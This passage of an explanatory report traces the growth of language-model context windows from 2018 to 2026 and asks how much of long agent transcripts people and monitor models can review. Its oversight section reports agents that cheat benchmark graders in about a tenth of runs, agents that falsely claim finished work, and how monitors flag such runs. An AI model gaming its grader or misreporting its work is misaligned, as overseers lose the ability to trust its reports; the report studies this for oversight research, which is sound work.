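# Context window growth and the oversight of long-horizon AI agents: history, forecasts and the reviewing workload

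## Background: tokens, context windows, agents and oversight

A context window is the largest amount of text that a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can process at once. Developers measure it in tokens, short pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. In 2018 a leading model could process 512 tokens, roughly a page. The leading models of December 2026 can process about a million. Since 2018 developers have also turned these models into agents, which can work on a task for hours or days by running commands, reading files and searching for information. An agent leaves a record of what it did, and anyone checking its work has to read that record or have a machine read it.

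How large will context windows and agents' external memories become by 2030? As agents work for longer and carry notes between sessions, how much of the record they leave can people and monitoring models still review?

### Tokens and the length of things

A model has a fixed vocabulary of numbered tokens, and a program called a tokenizer turns text into those numbers before the model receives it. *The difference between tokens and words* (2025) gives the example of "Hello world!", which the tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 turns into 9906, 1917 and 0, one number for each word and one for the exclamation mark. Tokens often don't match whole words. IBM's *What is a context window?* gives the example of "amoral", which splits into "a" and "moral". Capital letters, spaces and the choice of model can also change the tokens. The differences between languages are much larger. IBM cites a 2024 study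 in which a Telugu sentence had fewer characters than its English equivalent but took more than seven times as many tokens, so the same context window holds far less Telugu than English.

OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* suggests four characters, or three quarters of a word, per token in English. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, uses the same ratio (4/3 tokens per word), along with rules of thumb of 250 to 500 words per page and 10 tokens per line of computer code. IBM uses 1.5 tokens per word, about an eighth more, but this difference matters little when comparing lengths that differ by factors of ten or a hundred. A million tokens is about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a tutorial from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

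| Text | Size | Tokens | Share of a million-token window |
|---|---|---|---|
| One page | 400 words | about 530 | 0.05% |
| A 50-page report | 20,000 words | about 27,000 | 3% |
| A novel of ordinary length | 90,000 words | 120,000 | 12% |
| *Moby-Dick* | Anthropic's comparison | about 330,000 | a third |
| A codebase | 100,000 lines | 1,000,000 | all of it |

### What a model has to go on

A model's answer can draw on information from only two places, the model's weights and its context window. The weights are billions of numbers that are set during training and don't change in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the company's technical documentation, likens the context window to "working memory" and contrasts it with the much larger body of text used in training.

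A model therefore retains nothing of a conversation by itself. When a user sends a second message, the application also resends the first message and the model's reply, and the model processes all of it as if for the first time. If a user mentions a preference on Tuesday, the software can save a note of it and put that note into the window on Thursday, ahead of the user's first message, so that the chatbot appears to remember.

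The user's own words are usually a small part of what the window holds. It also holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the tools the model may use, the results those tools return, and any images and documents. The model's output takes up space too, including the reasoning it writes before it answers. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, has a window of a million tokens, of which a single reply can fill up to 128,000. If the input alone is too long, Anthropic's service rejects the request. To continue, an application has to drop some older material or replace it with a shorter version, a step developers call compaction.

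### A coding agent at work

An agent consists of a model and a program around it, the harness, which carries out the model's requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model its instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command that prints a file. The model cannot run the command itself, so the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the existing text and sends the full text to the model again. This loop repeats until the model produces a message for the user with no further tool request.

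Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates such a session in the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and gives token counts. The user's request to fix a login bug takes 45 tokens. By then the harness has loaded 7,850 tokens, including a system prompt (4,200), the project's instructions (1,800) and notes that the model saved in earlier sessions (680). The model processes all of this and requests the file that handles logins. The harness returns the file, and the model processes everything again, with the file at the end, before requesting a second file.

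| Call to the model | What is new | New tokens | Tokens the model reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standing material and the user's instruction | 7,895 | 7,895 |
| 2 | Result of the first tool call: the login file | 2,400 | 10,295 |
| 3 | Result of the second: another file, plus a project rule that loads automatically | 1,480 | 11,775 |

After three calls the context is 11,775 tokens long, but the model has processed 29,965. (The simulation gives no separate count for the model's own brief requests, so both figures are slightly low.) The gap widens as the session goes on. If every call adds *k* tokens, then *n* calls leave a context of *kn* tokens, while the model reads

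*k* + 2*k* + … + *nk* = *kn*(*n* + 1)/2.

If an agent makes a hundred calls that each add 1,000 tokens, its context grows to 100,000 tokens, but the model reads just over five million tokens in total. Bolin acknowledges that the amount of data sent grows quadratically over the loop. The expense is tolerable because each request begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the provider can store its processing of that part and reuse it. This technique, called prompt caching, makes the repeated text cheaper, but cached tokens still occupy the context window.

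### Three lengths, and a fourth number that looks like one

"Length" can refer to three quantities. The advertised window is the maximum length the developer states for a model. The effective context length is the longest input on which the model still does a given task at a given accuracy. The transcript length is the size of the record an agent's run leaves, counting each piece of text once.

A model's advertised context window can be much longer than the input it can search reliably. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in June 2025, had an advertised window of a million tokens. Epoch AI reports that on a test of retrieving a particular passage from a long conversation containing seven similar passages as distractors, the model scored above 80% only when the conversation was about 8,000 tokens long. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) gives an average length of 122,800 tokens for runs in CompanyBench,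 a set of agent tasks. A transcript of that length would fit into Gemini 2.5 Pro's advertised window eight times over, but it would be about fifteen times as long as the conversations on which the model scored above 80%. A monitoring model may therefore be unable to search a transcript well even when the transcript fits in its window.

An effective length means little without the task used to measure it. For the same Gemini model, Epoch AI's main estimate was about 877,000 tokens, more than a hundred times the figure above. That estimate combines a story-comprehension test with an easier, single-distractor version of the retrieval test, and it is partly extrapolated because the story test stops at 192,000 tokens. Transcript lengths also vary with the task. *CompAct-Bench* reports an average of only 8,800 tokens for SWE-bench, a standard collection of software bugs, but it kept only tasks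 that the agent solved in all three attempts, and harder tasks may well run longer. Even the advertised window can depend on the product. According to *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 had a window of a million tokens when programmers accessed it directly and 400,000 inside Codex.

The context window also doesn't limit the length of the transcript. Compaction lets a run continue after the window has filled, and an agent can hand part of its job to a second agent with its own window. In Anthropic's simulated session, the second agent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns a 420-token summary, and only the summary enters the main agent's context. To check the summary, a reviewer also needs the files that the second agent read.

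Total tokens processed is a confusing measure because it counts context again each time the model re-reads it. Desai and colleagues gave agents 20 large software projects, such as building a compiler or a working copy of Slack, and logged 1,300 runs. The average run processed 27.2 million tokens, the median 7.6 million and the largest 877.4 million. The models' context windows ranged from 197,000 to a million tokens. A reviewer would have fewer tokens to read than these totals suggest, because the models wrote only about 0.5% of the total, or about 148,000 tokens per run, and most of the rest was earlier context being re-read. The transcript of a run is longer than the model's own writing but shorter than the total, since it also contains each tool result once.

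The same is true of a single run. In *Fable 5's 38-Minute Kernel, Part II*, Suiche describes how Claude Fable 5 wrote the core of an operating system. The model produced about 407,000 tokens, received about 11,000 tokens of fresh input and read 27.5 million from the cache. The new text is somewhat longer than *Moby-Dick*, and the total processed is about 66 times as long as the new text. The size of the finished core is a poor guide to the size of the run's record. The core had about 5,100 lines, or 51,000 tokens at ten per line, which is an eighth of what the model wrote. Suiche describes the output as almost all code, so either the lines were longer than that or much of the code never reached the final files, and probably both.

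### Oversight, and who does it

In this report, oversight of agents means reading the records of their work, during or after it, and acting on what is found. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues used the word more broadly in *Loss of Oversight*, a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, to include audits of a model before release. They interviewed 25 experts and concluded that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless developers intervene. They also discuss the danger that future models may reason in internal states instead of text, which would remove some of the most informative parts of the record. Length is a separate difficulty, since a long record may go unread even if it is complete and legible.

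Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a transcript as the full record of one run, including outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. The outcome is the state of the world after the agent finishes. An agent may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation, and a reviewer who sees only the transcript could miss the error. Checking the outcome could catch it, but would not show how the agent got there or what else it accessed or changed.

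Users are the largest group of overseers and often see the least. In Anthropic's simulation, the context contains 19,685 tokens by the time the agent has fixed the login bug, and the user's screen has shown about 2,200 of them in full. The screen shows file contents and test results as one-line notices and omits the standing instructions. In Codex, the user's computer receives the model's reasoning as a summary plus an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt. Developers can therefore have access to more than their customers, and they read transcripts from both their own tests and actual use. Outside assessors (government institutes, nonprofit evaluators and academics) either run agents themselves or depend on what developers let them see.

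None of these people can read everything, so they use monitors, which are programs or models that read transcripts and flag the ones that need attention. A monitor can be as simple as a search for forbidden commands, which is fast and cheap but fails when an agent does the same thing in an unexpected way. A language model handles free text better, but it costs more and needs to be checked against human judgment. Human experts set the standard, but they are slow and expensive. Anthropic describes these trade-offs for grading tests, and they apply to monitoring for much the same reasons.

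If an action is flagged while the agent is still working, a developer can block it, roll it back or have the model try again. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists these options among current safeguards. Once the agent has finished, the developer can only repair any damage and investigate.

Desai and colleagues used an after-the-fact monitor. A language model helped them examine all 1,300 runs and gave each a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of about 0.3 meant a first step towards cheating, such as probing the program that would grade the work, and 0.85 or more meant a deliberate cheat in the submitted work. By this measure, 13.8% of runs contained at least an attempt to cheat and 10.2% contained a submitted cheat. The benchmark's other defences stopped all 132 submitted cheats from earning credit. The researchers treat their percentages as lower bounds because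 the audit would have missed any cheat that left no trace in the transcript. They did not measure the audit's miss rate, the share of problematic runs that it failed to flag.

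## 2017 to 2022: Why windows stayed at a few thousand tokens

OpenAI's first three GPT models had context windows of 512 tokens (GPT-1, 2018), 1,024 (GPT-2, 2019) and 2,048 (GPT-3, 2020). Over those two years, the number of parameters rose about 1,500-fold, from 117 million to 175 billion, while the window quadrupled. Rickard's *The Context Length Observation* lists one more doubling in 2022, to 4,096 tokens for GPT-3.5.

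The window of ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022 on a GPT-3.5 model, is harder to establish. In *13,000 tokens back*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one user recalled an official limit of 4,000 tokens but found that the chatbot could still repeat the first message of a conversation about 13,000 tokens long. The thread contains two possible explanations, a larger window or some technique for summarising older messages, but the test can't distinguish between them. So 4,096 tokens is a reasonable figure for the model, but it is still unclear how much of a conversation ChatGPT kept at launch.

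### How attention works

All these models are transformers, a design that comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width (12,288 in GPT-3). The vectors pass through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3), and each layer updates them. Most of the arithmetic in a layer handles each token separately. Attention is the step that moves information between tokens, and in a GPT model it works like this:

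1. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three matrices of weights, which gives three new vectors: a query, a key and a value.
2. It compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far, including its own. The comparison is a dot product (multiply the matching entries, then add up the results), divided by the square root of the vectors' length to keep the scores from growing too large.
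3. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
4. The layer multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results. This weighted sum is the output for the current token.

The output is softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*ₖ)*V*, where the matrices *Q*, *K* and *V* contain the queries, keys and values, and *d*ₖ is the length of a key. If the third token in a text gets scores of 2, 1 and 3 against the three keys, softmax gives weights of 24.5%, 9% and 66.5%, so about two thirds of the output comes from the token's own value. GPT-3 does this 96 times in parallel in every layer. Each of these "heads" works with vectors of 128 numbers, which gives a full width of 96 × 128 = 12,288.

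Each token is compared with its own key and the key of every earlier token, so the hundredth token needs a hundred comparisons. A text of *n* tokens therefore needs 1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2 comparisons per head, which is about 2.1 million for GPT-3's full window and 500 billion for a million tokens. The million-token text is 488 times as long as GPT-3's window but needs about 238,000 times as many comparisons.

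Vaswani and colleagues pointed out that attention needs less computation than the older recurrent designs when the number of tokens is smaller than the model's width, which was usually true of the sentences in machine translation. To reduce computation for very long texts, they suggested comparing each token only with its neighbours, and left that to future work.

### Counting the operations in GPT-3

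GPT-3's dimensions help show how long a text must be before the quadratic growth in computation starts to matter. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) counts two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. For GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, that comes to 350 billion operations per token, whatever the length of the text.

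Attention comes on top. Comparing a query with one key takes 2 operations for each unit of width, and adding the weighted value takes another 2. Across all layers, a new token at the end of a text therefore needs

4 × length × width × layers

operations. For GPT-3 this is 4 × 12,288 × 96, or about 4.7 million operations for every token already in the context. With a full window of 2,048 tokens, attention takes 9.7 billion operations, less than 3% of the work that the parameters do. The two become equal at about 74,000 tokens.

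Published counts of attention's compute differ by a factor of two. Kaplan and colleagues use 2 instead of 4 in the attention term, and *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) notes that other researchers use double their figure. A derivation in *CWM* (2025) suggests why. The full calculation gives 4, but a GPT model compares each token only with earlier ones, and the average token has half the text before it. So 4 is right for the last token and 2 for the average over a whole text. Using 2, attention would need as much compute as the parameters at about 147,000 tokens instead of 74,000.

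Both counts are somewhat too high for the real GPT-3, which alternates between full attention and layers in which each token attends only to nearby ones (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*). With or without this correction, arithmetic can't explain why the window of a model this large stopped at 2,048 tokens.

The quadratic growth of attention compute explains short windows better in small models than in large ones. For the last token in the window, attention to earlier tokens takes as much compute as the rest of the model once the window reaches six times the model's width. In the smallest GPT-3 model, which has a width of 768, that happens at about 4,600 tokens. *Ring Attention with Blockwise Transformers for Near-Infinite Context* (2023) applies the same kind of count to training. If the total amount of training text stays the same, lengthening the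 context from about 4,000 tokens to a million multiplies the compute by 20 to 40 for small models. For a model as wide as the largest GPT-3, the same formula gives about 14 times. That is still a large increase, but it is far less than the square of the increase in length, because longer training examples also mean fewer of them.

### The KV cache

Memory was a tighter constraint. A model writes one token at a time, and every new query uses the keys and values of all earlier tokens. The system stores these in the chip's memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them at each step. Prompt caching, which makes long agent runs affordable, keeps this cache between requests.

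For each token, GPT-3 has to store a key and a value in every layer, each with 12,288 numbers. At two bytes per number, that is

2 × 96 × 12,288 × 2 bytes ≈ 4.7 MB

for about four characters of English. A full window takes up nearly 10 GB. The A100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2020, has 40 or 80 GB of memory, according to Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*. GPT-3's parameters need 350 GB at the same precision, so the model already has to be spread over at least five of the larger chips, and 36 users with full windows would need as much memory again.

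| Tokens in context | Attention operations for the next token | Compared with the parameters' 350 billion | KV cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2.4 billion | 0.7% | 2.4 GB |
| 2,048 | 9.7 billion | 2.8% | 9.7 GB |
| 8,192 | 39 billion | 11% | 39 GB |
| 74,000 | 349 billion | 100% | 349 GB |
| 1,000,000 | 4.7 trillion | 13.5 times | 4.7 TB |

The second and fourth columns match because attention performs about one operation for each byte of cache, which is very little arithmetic for the amount of data the chip has to move. At a million tokens, a single conversation would fill 59 of the 80 GB chips before counting the model itself. (GPT-3 could never have run at that length. The GPT models of this period learned a separate vector for each position in the window, and GPT-3 had none for position 2,049.)

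Training also took a lot of memory, because the usual software stored each head's full *n* × *n* table of attention weights for the step that adjusts the parameters. For one 2,048-token text in a model of GPT-3's size with full attention in every layer, these tables would take up about 77 GB. For a million tokens, a single head's table would need 2 TB.

### Cheaper attention, and why it didn't take over

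Researchers tried to get around these costs early on. *Transformer-XL* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2019) kept the usual attention but, instead of starting afresh with each segment of text, stored the model's internal results for the previous segment so that tokens in the new one could draw on them. Each layer lets the model draw on information from one segment further back. By the researchers' measure, the model could use dependencies 450% longer than a plain transformer could.

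Reformer and Longformer reduced the number of comparisons. Softmax gives almost no weight to keys that match a query poorly, so a model could skip most of them if it could identify them in advance. *Reformer* (2020) uses hashing to estimate which keys will match. As *Efficient Transformers* (2020) explains, a random projection assigns each vector to a bucket so that similar vectors tend to land together, and the model then processes the text bucket by bucket. The computation grows with *n* log *n* instead of *n*².

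*Longformer* (Beltagy, Peters and Cohan, 2020) used the neighbourhood idea from 2017. The model compares each token with a fixed number of tokens on either side, so computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, and stacked layers can still pass information over long distances. A few chosen tokens, such as those in a question about the document, are compared with every other token. Longformer could process 4,096 tokens, eight times as many as BERT, a widely used Google model of the time. On long documents, it consistently outperformed a comparable 512-token model.

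None of the three replaced full attention in the leading models, for several reasons. Dao and colleagues observe that many approximate methods gave no real speedup because their designers counted operations and ignored the time that chips spend moving data. In their tests on texts of 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, Reformer was only 1.3 times as fast as standard attention, with an average accuracy of 57.6% against 59.3%. Longformer needed custom GPU code because standard software didn't support its pattern of comparisons, and someone had to choose the connected tokens for each task, which is awkward for a general-purpose model. In a model as large as GPT-3, eliminating the attention arithmetic entirely would have removed less than 3% of the total at 2,048 tokens. Beltagy and colleagues' language-modelling experiments used models of 41 and 102 million parameters, in which attention is a much larger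 share of the work.

Models with less compute-intensive attention may also have improved less as they grew. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues trained ten designs at several sizes and found that the plain transformer gained the most from scale. Another of the designs, Performer, approximates attention using computation proportional to the text's length. Going from about 220 million to 740 million parameters improved the plain transformer's perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by 8.4%, and Performer's by only 2.7%. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the transformer rose from 74.0 to 78.3 while Performer fell from 53.4 to 52.4. The study didn't include Transformer-XL, Reformer or Longformer, so it is only indirect evidence about them. It would still have given a developer planning a very expensive training run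 a good reason to stay with the plain transformer.

Half of GPT-3's layers used a banded form of sparse attention much like Longformer's, and developers returned to sparse attention for the long context windows of 2025 and 2026.

### FlashAttention

Dao and colleagues changed how the chip computes attention without changing the mathematics. An A100 has a large main memory, which moves 1.5 to 2 TB per second, and a very small memory beside its processors (192 KB for each of the 108), which is about ten times as fast. Standard attention spends much of its time moving data to and from the main memory. It writes the full table of scores there, reads it back to apply softmax, writes out the weights and reads those back to combine the values.

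FlashAttention loads small blocks of queries, keys and values into the fast memory and finishes the work on each block there, so the full table never reaches the main memory. Softmax complicates this because each weight depends on the sum over all the scores. FlashAttention therefore keeps a running total and corrects the earlier result as new blocks arrive. In the example with scores of 2, 1 and 3, suppose the first block holds only the first two tokens, with provisional weights of 73% and 27%. When the third score arrives, the total roughly triples, so the chip multiplies the earlier result by 0.335 and adds the third value with a weight of 66.5%. The first two weights shrink to 24.5% and 9%, the same as before. In training, FlashAttention also recomputes the scores instead of storing them for reuse.

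Dao and colleagues timed standard attention and FlashAttention on a mid-sized version of GPT-2 with 1,024 tokens. FlashAttention performed 13% more operations, but it cut memory traffic from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. Its memory use grew in proportion to the sequence length instead of the square of that length.

The savings could go toward longer windows. The smallest GPT-2 took 4.7 days to train with a 1,024-token window using the training software Megatron-LM, and 3.6 days with a 4,096-token window using FlashAttention. But the longer window brought only a modest gain. Perplexity fell from 18.2 at 1,024 tokens to 17.6 at 2,048 and 17.5 at 4,096. Short training documents may be part of the reason. Rickard notes that most documents in Common Crawl, the web archive that supplied 60% of GPT-3's training mix, have fewer than 2,000 tokens, and a model can't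 learn much about distant text from short documents.

Rickard also wrongly credits FlashAttention with making the computation linear in the length of the text. Each query is still compared with every earlier key, so doubling the text still quadruples the operations in attention. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) points out that even the memory traffic remains quadratic, though with a much smaller constant. FlashAttention also left the KV cache at its full size. A model with GPT-3's dimensions and full attention would still have needed 4.7 TB for a million tokens. Reducing that required changing the model itself, for example by letting several heads share one set of keys and values.

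## 2023 to mid-2025: From 8,000 tokens to ten million

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, according to Fortune (2023). The standard version had a window of 8,192 tokens, twice that of GPT-3.5, and OpenAI gave some customers limited access to a version with 32,768. The longer version cost twice as much per token, at 6 cents per thousand input tokens instead of 3, so filling its window once cost about $1.97. OpenAI granted access to the two versions at different rates, depending on capacity, and said it was still improving the model's quality on long inputs.

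Eight weeks later, Anthropic's *Introducing 100K Context Windows* (2023) announced that Claude's window had grown from 9,000 tokens to 100,000. To demonstrate this, the company gave a Claude model the full text of *The Great Gatsby* (72,000 tokens) with one line changed to make Mr Carraway a software engineer working on machine learning tools at Anthropic. The model found the change in 22 seconds. The test was fairly easy, since a software engineer stands out in a novel from 1925, but the book would not have fit in GPT-4's context window.

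OpenAI overtook Anthropic again on 6 November 2023 by announcing GPT-4 Turbo, which had a window of 128,000 tokens (*New models and developer products announced at DevDay*, 2023). Fifteen days later, Anthropic retook the lead by raising Claude's limit to 200,000 (*Introducing Claude 2.1*, 2023). The programmer Willison (2023) remarked that Claude had lost one of its main selling points to GPT-4 Turbo and now had it back. Long inputs were also getting cheaper. OpenAI charged 1 cent per thousand input tokens for GPT-4 Turbo, so a full window cost $1.28. That was about a third less than a full window of the longer-context version of GPT-4, which held a quarter as much text.

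Google made the largest jump. On 15 February 2024 it announced Gemini 1.5 Pro with a standard window of 128,000 tokens, up from 32,000 in its predecessor, and up to a million for a limited group of developers and business customers (Pichai and Hassabis, 2024, *Our next-generation model*). Google said the larger window could hold more than 700,000 words or 30,000 lines of code, although one of its own demonstrations used over 100,000 lines. That May it doubled the window to two million tokens, at first behind a waiting list (Velloso and Woodward, 2024, *Gemini 1.5 Pro updates, 1.5 Flash debut and 2 new Gemma models*). Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called this a step towards "infinite context" in the company's keynote (Google, 2024).

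| Date | Model | Window in tokens | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | 8,192 or 32,768 | Subscribers and developers from a waiting list; the longer version for fewer |
| 11 May 2023 | Claude | 100,000 | Anthropic's business customers |
| 6 November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 128,000 | Paying developers, as a preview |
| 21 November 2023 | Claude 2.1 | 200,000 | Developers and paying chat users |
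| 15 February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 million | A limited group |
| 27 June 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 million | All developers |
| August 2024 | LTM-2-mini | 100 million | Nobody outside the company |
| 5 April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | 10 million | Anyone, since Meta published the weights |

Magic, an AI programming start-up, announced that it had trained LTM-2-mini but did not put the model on sale at the time. In the announcement, which Willison quotes, Magic equated 100 million tokens with ten million lines of code or 750 novels. Meta did release Llama 4 Scout, but says it trained the model on texts of up to 256,000 tokens and relied on it to generalise to texts about 40 times as long. The advertised window is therefore a poor guide to the length the model can use well, which Epoch AI's accuracy measure puts at under 500 tokens.

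OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published few details of how they lengthened their models' context windows. Most of what outsiders know comes from research papers and open models such as Meta's Llama family. Those sources describe three changes: a way of encoding token positions that also works for longer texts, a smaller KV cache, and a way of splitting one text across many chips.

### Stretching the positions

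Su and colleagues introduced rotary position encoding in 2021, and Meta used it in the Llama models. It replaces learned position vectors, which GPT-3 used, with a rule that covers any position.

Take an attention head whose queries and keys are 128 numbers long. The rule treats these numbers as 64 pairs, and each pair as a point on a plane. Before the layer compares a query with a key, it rotates every point around the origin by an angle that depends on the token's position. For the token at position *m*, it rotates pair *i* by

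*m* × 10,000^(−*i*/64) radians, with *i* running from 0 to 63.

The dot product of two points depends on their lengths and the angle between them. Suppose a query is at position 105 and a key is at position 100. Adding 1,000 tokens to the start of the text rotates both points by the same extra amount, so the angle between them and their dot product stay the same. The encoding therefore gives the model the distance between two tokens (here, five), not their absolute positions.

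The pairs turn at different speeds, somewhat like the hands of a clock. The first pair turns by 57° with each token and completes a circle about every six tokens, which helps the model tell nearby tokens apart. The last pair takes about 54,000 tokens to complete a circle and can represent long distances.

The formula gives an angle for position one million, but the model may not be able to use it. Meta trained Llama 2 on texts of 4,096 tokens, over which the last pair turns through only 27°. At position 32,768 it has turned through 217°, which is outside the range it covered in training. A model run past its training length without adjustment soon produces nonsense.

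Chen and colleagues at Meta proposed position interpolation in June 2023. It avoids the unfamiliar angles by squeezing the positions together. To stretch a 4,096-token model eightfold, the software divides every position by 8, so that token 32,768 gets the angles that belonged to token 4,096. The model then needs a little further training to adapt to fractional positions. Chen and colleagues extended the first Llama models from 2,048 tokens to 32,768 with no more than 1,000 extra training steps, a tiny fraction of the original training.

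The drawback is that squeezing affects the fast pairs as much as the slow ones. After an eightfold stretch, the first pair turns by only 7° per token instead of 57°, so neighbouring tokens become harder to tell apart. YaRN, a method that Peng and colleagues published later in 2023, treats the pairs differently according to how often they turn:

- Pairs that complete more than 32 circles within the training length stay as they were. The model has seen all their angles many times. In Llama 2 these are the first 21 pairs.
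- Pairs that complete less than one circle get the full squeeze, because a longer text would take them to new angles. These are the last 18.
- The 25 pairs in between get a mixture of the two.

YaRN also multiplies the attention scores by a factor that grows slowly as the context is stretched, to about 1.46 for an eightfold extension. In a longer text, the softmax spreads attention over more tokens, and larger scores help keep it concentrated on the best matches. Peng and colleagues used the method to extend Llama 2's context window to 128,000 tokens.

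A related method is to raise the 10,000 in the formula, which slows most of the pairs and leaves the first unchanged. The company Gradient did this in stages to extend Llama 3's window from 8,000 tokens to about a million. Code Llama, which Rickard cites as an example of lengthening a window after the main training, went from Llama 2's 4,000 tokens to 16,000 in a similar way.

These methods mattered because developers had little long text to train on, and training on it was expensive. They could now do most of the training on short texts and add a brief stage on long ones. Stretching the encoding makes it possible to process a long input, but it does not teach the model to find or combine information across that input, nor does it reduce the memory required.

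### Sharing keys and values

GPT-3's KV cache holds separate keys and values for every attention head. A model can use a smaller cache, without reducing the number of query heads, if several of them share the same keys and values. In 2019 Shazeer proposed using a single set of keys and values for all the heads in a layer, which saved a great deal of memory but could lower the quality of the output. In 2023 Ainslie and colleagues at Google proposed a compromise, grouped-query attention, in which each small group of query heads shares one set.

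Llama 3.1 70B, an open model that Meta released in July 2024 with a window of 128,000 tokens, uses this compromise. It has 80 layers with 64 query heads each, but only 8 sets of keys and values per layer. Every key and value is 128 numbers long, at two bytes per number. For each token the cache therefore needs

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes,

or about 0.33 MB. With a separate set for each of the 64 heads it would need eight times as much, 2.6 MB. GPT-3 needed 4.7 MB.

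| Tokens in context | GPT-3's dimensions | Llama 3.1 70B without sharing | Llama 3.1 70B as released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 39 GB | 21 GB | 2.7 GB |
| 128,000 | 604 GB | 336 GB | 42 GB |
| 1,000,000 | 4.7 TB | 2.6 TB | 330 GB |
| 10,000,000 | 47 TB | 26 TB | 3.3 TB |

At a million tokens, the cache for one conversation takes up 330 GB and fits on five 80 GB chips, while a model with GPT-3's dimensions would need 59. The cache is still more than twice the size of the model itself, whose 70 billion parameters take up 140 GB. Magic calculated that at 100 million tokens, Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in the family, would need 638 of Nvidia's H100 chips per user to store the cache. The model's published dimensions (126 layers, again with 8 sets of keys and values) give 51.6 TB, or 645 chips of 80 GB, so Magic's figure is about right. Magic said that LTM-2-mini needed a small fraction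 of one chip's memory for the same context, and that its method used about a thousandth as much computation per generated token as Llama's attention.

Sharing also speeds up text generation, because the chip has less data to fetch for each new token. It does not reduce the arithmetic of attention, because all 64 query heads still compare their queries with a key for every earlier token.

### Splitting one text over many chips

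Even with shared heads, a text of a million tokens is too long for one chip. *Ring Attention with Blockwise Transformers for Near-Infinite Context* describes a way to divide a single text among many of them. Suppose four chips have to process a million tokens:

1. Each chip takes a quarter of the text and computes the queries, keys and values for its 250,000 tokens.
2. Each chip compares its own queries with its own keys. While it works, it sends a copy of its keys and values to the next chip in the ring and receives another set from the chip behind it.
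3. Each chip compares its queries with the set it has just received, while passing that set on.
4. After four rounds, every block of queries has met every block of keys, and no chip has held more than a small part of the whole at any time.

The chips can combine the results of the rounds because they use the same running total as FlashAttention. The answer is the same as if one very large chip had done the whole computation.

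Sending data between chips is slow, so the method works well only if each transfer finishes before the computation it overlaps with. Doubling a chip's share of the text doubles the data it sends but quadruples the comparisons in each round, so the transfers add almost no time when each share is long enough. The minimum length is roughly the chip's speed in operations per second divided by the connection's speed in bytes per second. An A100 can perform 312 trillion operations per second and send about 300 billion bytes per second to another chip in the same machine, so each chip needs at least about 1,000 tokens. Over a network connection of 12.5 billion bytes per second, the minimum is about 25,000 tokens.

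Ring attention replaced a hard limit on the window with one that grows in proportion to the number of chips a developer is willing to use for one text, which is why the paper's title refers to "near-infinite" context. The total computation still grows with the square of the length.

### Why Google held back ten million tokens

*What is a long context window?* (Gartenberg, 2024) reports that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro team originally planned for a window of 128,000 tokens. Nikolay Savinov, one of the research leads, suggested one million as an ambitious target. The researchers reached 512,000, then one million, and then ten million in internal tests. Google released a one-million-token window and later a two-million-token window, but never released the ten-million-token version.

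Epoch AI attributes the decision to high costs, and Savinov's remarks at the time of the launch are consistent with that. He told Gartenberg that ten million tokens was "close to the thermal limit" of Google's chips, and that the model might handle more as hardware improved. Even the one-million-token window was slow enough that Google warned its first testers about delays.

Google has not published Gemini's dimensions, but those of Llama 3.1 70B give a rough idea of the computation required. For each token of input, the parameters take 140 billion operations. Attention takes about 1.3 million operations multiplied by the square of the input's length in tokens. Reading a million tokens therefore takes about 1.5 million trillion operations, or 24 minutes on one H100 running at its peak speed of about a thousand trillion per second. Reading ten million takes 91 times as much, about 37 hours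 on one chip. A provider can divide the work among hundreds of chips to get an answer in minutes, but it still has to pay for all of them. The cache would occupy 3.3 TB, the memory of 41 chips, for as long as the user kept asking questions about the same text.

Unlike Llama, Gemini 1.5 Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that only some parts of the network, the "experts", process any given token. This reduces the computation for the parameters but not for attention, so it would have helped very little at ten million tokens.

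Google tried to lower customers' costs by another method, prompt caching. When the company opened the two-million-token window to all developers, Kilpatrick, Basu Mallick and Kofman (2024) acknowledged in *Gemini 1.5 Pro 2M context window, code execution capabilities, and Gemma 2* that larger windows could raise customers' bills, and suggested caching for anyone who sends the same text repeatedly. Processing the text the first time still costs as much as before, though, and the provider has to store the cache.

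### How fast windows grew

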